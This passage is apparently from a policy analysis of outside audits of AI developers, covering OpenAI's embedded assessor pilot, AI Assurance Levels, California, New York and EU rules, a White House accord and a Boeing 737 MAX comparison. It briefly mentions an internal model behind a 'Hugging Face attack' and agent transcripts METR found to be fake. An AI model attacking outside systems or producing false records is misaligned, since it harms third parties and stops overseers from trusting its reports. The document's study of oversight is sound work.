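The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This gives its members information that management has not filtered, which may help the committee more than another reform of its membership. It also counts against the idea that a committee makes outsiders unnecessary, because this committee relies on outsiders to learn what is happening.

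### What the assessors may publish

The pilot's publication terms are clearly better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts with testers, which readers can compare with what Apollo and Transluce have disclosed about the pilot.

| Term | Contract excerpts, November 2025 | Pilot, November 2026 |
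|---|---|---|
| Approval | OpenAI had to approve publications in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Unfavourable findings | No specific protection in the excerpts | OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Terms of the contract | Confidential | Apollo and Transluce can describe their conditions |
| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agreed | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

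The most important change is to give assessors the right to describe the conditions they worked under. Without it, a reader of a mild report can't know whether the assessor found few problems or was limited in what they could say.

Two weaknesses remain. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "non-public information", which could cover almost everything an assessor sees inside the company. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, the kind behind the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model OpenAI never released, the SSC would find out but the public would not.

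### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI until his dismissal, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors really have the same access as employees and aren't hired for one specific job. Mowshowitz is more pleased with the programme and welcomes credible partners doing valuable work that OpenAI wasn't forced to allow, but he agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge.

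OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and this one gives deeper access than most outside evaluators had a year earlier. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027. However, the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between what Altman promised and what the programme provides. When he made the promise, he didn't need an industry standard to know that an ordinary employee can ask a colleague an unplanned question and follow up on the answer. OpenAI could close much of the gap by giving a date for wider access,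 or by saying which parts of the promise it has dropped and why.

### Anthropic's programme

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest public comparison to OpenAI's pilot, and it is further along. Before OpenAI announced the pilot, METR had published its October review of Anthropic's risk report and its November assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. NPR reports that the November assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and that some people responded by calling for regulation.

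METR's growing access at Anthropic supports OpenAI's argument that relationships with outside evaluators deepen, but Anthropic's redactions kept readers from benefiting as much. An independent evaluation needs both access and the freedom to publish, and neither company has yet shown that it will grant both at once.

The companies also differ in how they spread the work. OpenAI has four assessors, so it relies less on one organisation's judgement, but each assessor sees only part of the company. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments in succession and can compare one report with the next. Neither approach has run for more than a few years, which makes it harder to choose between them.

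### AI Assurance Levels

The label "independent assessment" hides large differences between these arrangements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
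| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | The near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

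The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A careless developer could fail a strong audit, and a weak audit doesn't mean the developer is careless.

Most outside assessments in January did not even reach AAL-1, because they relied on public information and public products. Such testers may not know the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether it left out bad results. Developers that shared more did so under private contracts, which let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

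Assessments also tend to examine a model in isolation, which can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company's staff use a copy without the same safeguards.

Results go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

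They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. American accounting has had something similar since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a nonprofit overseer that can investigate and fine the auditors of public companies. Companies still pay their own auditors under that system, so an overseer is a more modest reform than the one in Gujarat, though probably easier to introduce.

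The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed its advice. This is a reason to check that advice against evidence from other industries, such as the Gujarat trial, which the contributors had no part in.

### Grading the November programme

Brundage and colleagues wrote ten months before OpenAI's pilot began, so they did not grade it. The grade here is the author's own reading of the published terms, and the assessors' reports could change it.

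The pilot provides some of the access that AAL-2 calls for. METR can sample checkpoints and examine records from a training run, and Transluce can read raw reasoning from an internal model. Both kinds of access go well beyond sending prompts to a public product.

These evaluations are closer to AAL-1 in how much they rely on the company. OpenAI decides which models, tests and documents Transluce sees. It also approves which employees Apollo can talk to, and must confirm what they say unless Apollo finds independent proof. METR relies on OpenAI less because it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

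The first assessments are weakest in scope. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The assessments concentrate on unintended behaviour. None is designed to examine how well OpenAI protects its models from theft, or whether the SSC learns about employees' warnings. An AAL-2 audit would need to cover the whole company.

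The programme therefore rates AAL-1, with METR's and Apollo's parts approaching AAL-2. Goodfire's part gets no grade because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers. The four assessments together might amount to more than any one of them if the assessors could pool their confidential evidence and write a joint conclusion, but the published terms don't provide for that.

OpenAI could raise the grade without new technology by letting assessors choose whom to interview, adding security and decision-making to the scope, and giving someone other than management the final say on access. Reaching AAL-4 would require new technology. METR found in August that some of the agents' transcripts were fake, so even an honest company could unknowingly give an auditor false records.

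### Terms to ask for

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. A reader can ask any developer that cites an outside assessment for a similar statement. It should include:

- who chose the assessor, who can end the engagement, and whether the developer rejected any of the assessor's staff
- all payments and free computing, the share of the assessor's income they represent, and any investments, job offers or takeover talks
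- the exact question, including the models, training runs and parts of the company that were out of scope
- each request for access that the developer refused or met late
- how the assessor chose its interviewees, and whether employees could speak to it without their managers finding out
- who has the final say on redactions, how long the developer can delay publication, and whether the assessor can say that it disagrees
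- who received the full report, and what they had to do in response
- whether anyone else repeated part of the work, and when the conclusions expire

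## Check what laws and agreements require beyond internal committees

Developers set most of the terms on which outsiders examine them, and can refuse examination entirely where no law or binding agreement applies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union all chose not to rely on developers' internal bodies alone, but neither state ended up requiring an outside auditor.

### Five texts compared

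| Text | Duty inside the company | Outside check | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down, senior staff responsible for compliance | Yearly third-party audit from January 2026 | State attorney general | Vetoed on September 29, 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, including a description of internal governance | None required, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
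| New York's RAISE Act, as signed | Written safety protocol; no release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None required, but test records must let outsiders repeat the tests | State attorney general; up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025, then amended before it took effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Published safety framework, much like California's | None required; disclosure much like California's | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
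| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Board-level oversight of risk, and internal assurance, for example from a head of internal audit | Independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | European Commission, under the AI Act; up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Published in July 2025; signing is voluntary; the Commission's powers began on August 2, 2026 |

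SB 53 comes closest to accepting internal governance. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework, and it must then do what it described. The law doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, but a developer that used none must disclose that.

California's law does not require an audit, but it does more than leave safety to a company's internal committee. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

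For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum Californian fine for one violation is $1 million, or 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of three percent of turnover would be $600 million. Polluters in Gujarat cleaned up when the regulator could close them down. The Californian fine is unlikely to have that effect, although a company could be fined for several violations and would also suffer from the bad publicity.

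### What happened to the audit clauses

SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have relied on developers to certify their own compliance to a new state office. Legislators later dropped the office and added a yearly audit. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The company would have published a redacted report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

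This would have included a company's internal bodies in the audit, but the company would still have chosen and paid the auditor. A state agency would have had until January 2027 to write rules on auditors' independence, a year after the first audits were due, so the first auditors would have had little guidance except "best practices".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He did not object to the audits in his veto message. He then asked an expert group for advice, and the group argued for third-party assessment in its June 2025 report.

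Even so, the next audit clause was weaker. The July 2025 version of Wiener's SB 53 would have started audits only in 2030. Legislators removed the clause that September, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, a year after his veto. New York's bill called for a yearly independent audit when its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, but the version the legislature passed in June did not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

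Supporters of audit clauses argued that somebody needs to check whether a company keeps the promises in its published framework. Opponents answered that there was no agreed auditing standard and hardly any qualified auditors, that audits would be expensive, and that letting more people see a developer's secrets would make theft more likely.

There was a shortage of auditors in 2025, and a rushed mandate could have produced cheap, dishonest audits like Gujarat's. But a legal duty also creates demand for auditors. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required very large online platforms, including some run by Google and Meta, to pay for yearly independent audits, although few firms had done such work before. It bars auditors who sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, limits them to ten consecutive years with one client, and forbids fees that depend on the result.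 The law also requires an internal compliance team and bars managers from removing its head without the approval of the platform's governing body. The platform still picks its auditor, so the law doesn't remove the main conflict of interest. But Google and Meta already have to work with both an internal body and an outside auditor, so they can hardly argue that doing so is impossible.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but a company that lies about its risks or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fine deters companies only if someone is likely to notice the violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company saves $2 million by skipping tests it promised to run, and there is a 10 percent chance that an employee reports it. The expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000. A yearly audit that raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent would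 raise the expected fine to at most $800,000. That is still less than the company saves, so California would need a larger fine as well as an auditor to deter it.

### The exceptions in the EU code

Of the five texts now in use, only the EU code calls for outside testing. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows the evaluation to be internal. A developer that signs the code agrees to have independent external evaluators test the model as well, unless one of two exceptions applies.

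One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For each serious risk, the developer compares the new model with a reference model that has already met the code's conditions. The new model must not create a materially different way of causing harm, it must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability, and its design must give no other reason to expect more risk. If all of this holds, another outside test of that risk would probably find little. But the developer makes the comparison using its own tests, so if they miss a dangerous capability, the developer may skip the outside test that could have found it.

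The other exception applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to find any. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead, but must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

That rule is reasonable for a small market, since one busy evaluator should not be able to hold up every release in Europe. But a developer could abuse it by offering so little access or time that no serious evaluator applies, then reporting that it found nobody. The Commission could catch this by asking for the text of the call and the list of those who replied.

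The drafters also narrowed what outsiders would examine. Their March 2025 draft called for independent external assessments of a model's systemic risks, including tests of the model, but the final version requires only the tests. An evaluator can therefore meet the code's requirements without examining how the developer's committees make decisions.

A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Either way, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts come closer to independent oversight than anyone else in the table, because the developer neither chooses nor pays them.

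### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. In 2023 the Biden administration got leading developers to commit voluntarily to testing their models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the voluntary framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 as a continuation of that approach.

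On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to adopt "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Nobody signed for Amazon or Microsoft.

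Most of the text is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
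2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outsider added. The board committee also hears from the external auditor as well as from management, which avoids a common weakness.

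The signatories wrote that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not a law requires them. It is therefore very hard for any of the six to argue that outside checks add nothing. Earlier in 2026, Alphabet's board had called a third-party assessment of false information from its AI unnecessary. Google has not contradicted itself, because the Accord does not mention false information. But an investor could fairly ask why misinformation does not also need an outside auditor if one is critical for hacking.

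Under the Accord's third layer, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes in full, an outside auditor has to find out only whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer intends its filter to block 60 percent of requests for attack code, an auditor who finds that it blocks 61 percent can report that the control works. The Accord does not require a review of whether 60 percent is enough.

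A company may also choose between an auditor and an evaluator, so it could meet the requirement without any outsider testing its models, or without any outsider examining how it makes decisions.

### The deadlines of December and January

The Accord included no dates. On December 3, 2026, the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published a timetable, which appears in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

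| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

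The list of companies in December includes SpaceX, which owns xAI, in place of xAI itself.

The deadline for hiring an auditor is useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has met it. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and truthfully say a year later that the audit is still under way.

The order of the steps is also awkward, because the auditor is supposed to start before the company's minimum standards are due. For the first month, the auditor may have nothing definite to audit against. It could use that time to learn how the company works. It could also help write the standards, but then it would later be judging its own work.

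The board committee's meeting is due on the same day as the standards, 31 days after the deadline for hiring the auditor. OpenAI's embedded assessments last from six weeks to four months, so few auditors could finish a serious review of a whole company by then. The committee's first look at compliance will therefore probably rely on management's reports. The meeting is also the weakest promise, since the White House said each company "will aim to" hold it, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

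The published commitments also leave out several terms that mattered in Gujarat and in the embedded assessments:

- No regulator or court has the job of enforcing them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.
- No standard exists for who counts as an independent auditor, what access the auditor gets or how deep the audit must go.
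- Nothing requires a company to publish the audit, or even to say whether it passed.
- The company chooses the auditor and can presumably replace it.

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised that both insiders and outsiders would test the security of their models. More than two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary customer. The companies could say they had kept their promise, because it didn't specify how much access outsiders would get.

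A signatory could make its promise enforceable without waiting for federal action. If it included the external audit in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could fine it for not carrying out the audit. The signatory could still remove the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

Federal prosecutors also give companies a reason to get outside audits. On the day the White House set the deadlines, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted independent testing. Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding how to treat a company under investigation, so a developer with a good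 outside audit may fare better. But they do this only once they suspect a crime.

### What "self-policing" could mean

The Accord that Trump signed commits every company to using an independent outsider. Yet Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that just after signing it he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Mascellino reports that he also told journalists AI firms should police themselves.

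The remark and the text are compatible if he meant that the industry should police itself, with companies hiring outside auditors and no government regulator. This was the administration's general position that day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

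If he meant that each company can check itself, his remark contradicts the third layer. A company that quotes the president to show that its committee is enough leaves out part of what its executive signed.

Amodei, one of the signatories, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

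Industry self-regulation is another option, between voluntary promises and law. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine and expel its members. But the law requires brokers to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it.

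An AI version could solve some of the problems with hired auditors by collecting fees from every developer and then assigning and paying the auditors itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would be independent of any single company but not of the industry. If the six largest developers elected its board and no public agency supervised it, those developers could agree on a standard they all already meet.

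### The bills in Congress

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill on mandatory safety reviews. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intended to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

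The bill could have failed in the same way even if 99 senators had favoured it, so the failure is very weak evidence of how much support it had. It would be wrong to cite the failure as a decision by Congress that internal committees are enough.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than any of the state bills. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced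 AI.

A group of senators worked on a tougher bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that it too would override state AI laws. By the morning of the Accord, the senators' talks had stalled and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House event and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

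Much of the dispute was therefore over whether federal rules should replace state ones. A legislator could support outside audits and still vote against a bill that froze their own state's laws.

Two weeks before the Accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to separate these issues. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently" and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. It welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but warned that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The December timetable supports this criticism, since it lets the companies choose the auditor and decide how long the audit lasts.

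### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees check parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this for its 737 MAX, but they represented the FAA in that role. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to them, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

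The plane's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

The House transportation committee's September 2020 report blamed Boeing and the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported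 it.

The inspector general's reports of 2020 and 2021 focused on what the FAA knew. Boeing first presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system and said it would rarely activate, so the FAA did not examine it closely. Boeing later made the software much more powerful. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew this, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but the people who could have used that power were relying on an outdated description.

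The case supports checking whether managers can pressure an internal safety body's reviewers, and whether those reviewers learn of changes made after their first briefing. Congress responded to both problems in December 2020. It required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, made interfering with them punishable, and tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose. It kept delegation because the FAA lacks the staff to check every part of every aircraft itself.

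The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Boeing's reviewers worked under a regulator that had detailed standards and could ground every 737 MAX in the country, which it did three days after the second crash. An AI company's internal red team represents only the company, so in this respect AI developers have even less outside supervision than Boeing had.

Some differences favour the AI companies. American regulators relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer, so the 737 MAX doesn't prove that this always fails. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within minutes, though not one whose weights people have downloaded. Boeing's board had no committee dedicated to aircraft safety until August 2019, after both crashes, so we can't tell from this case whether a good one would have caught the problem.
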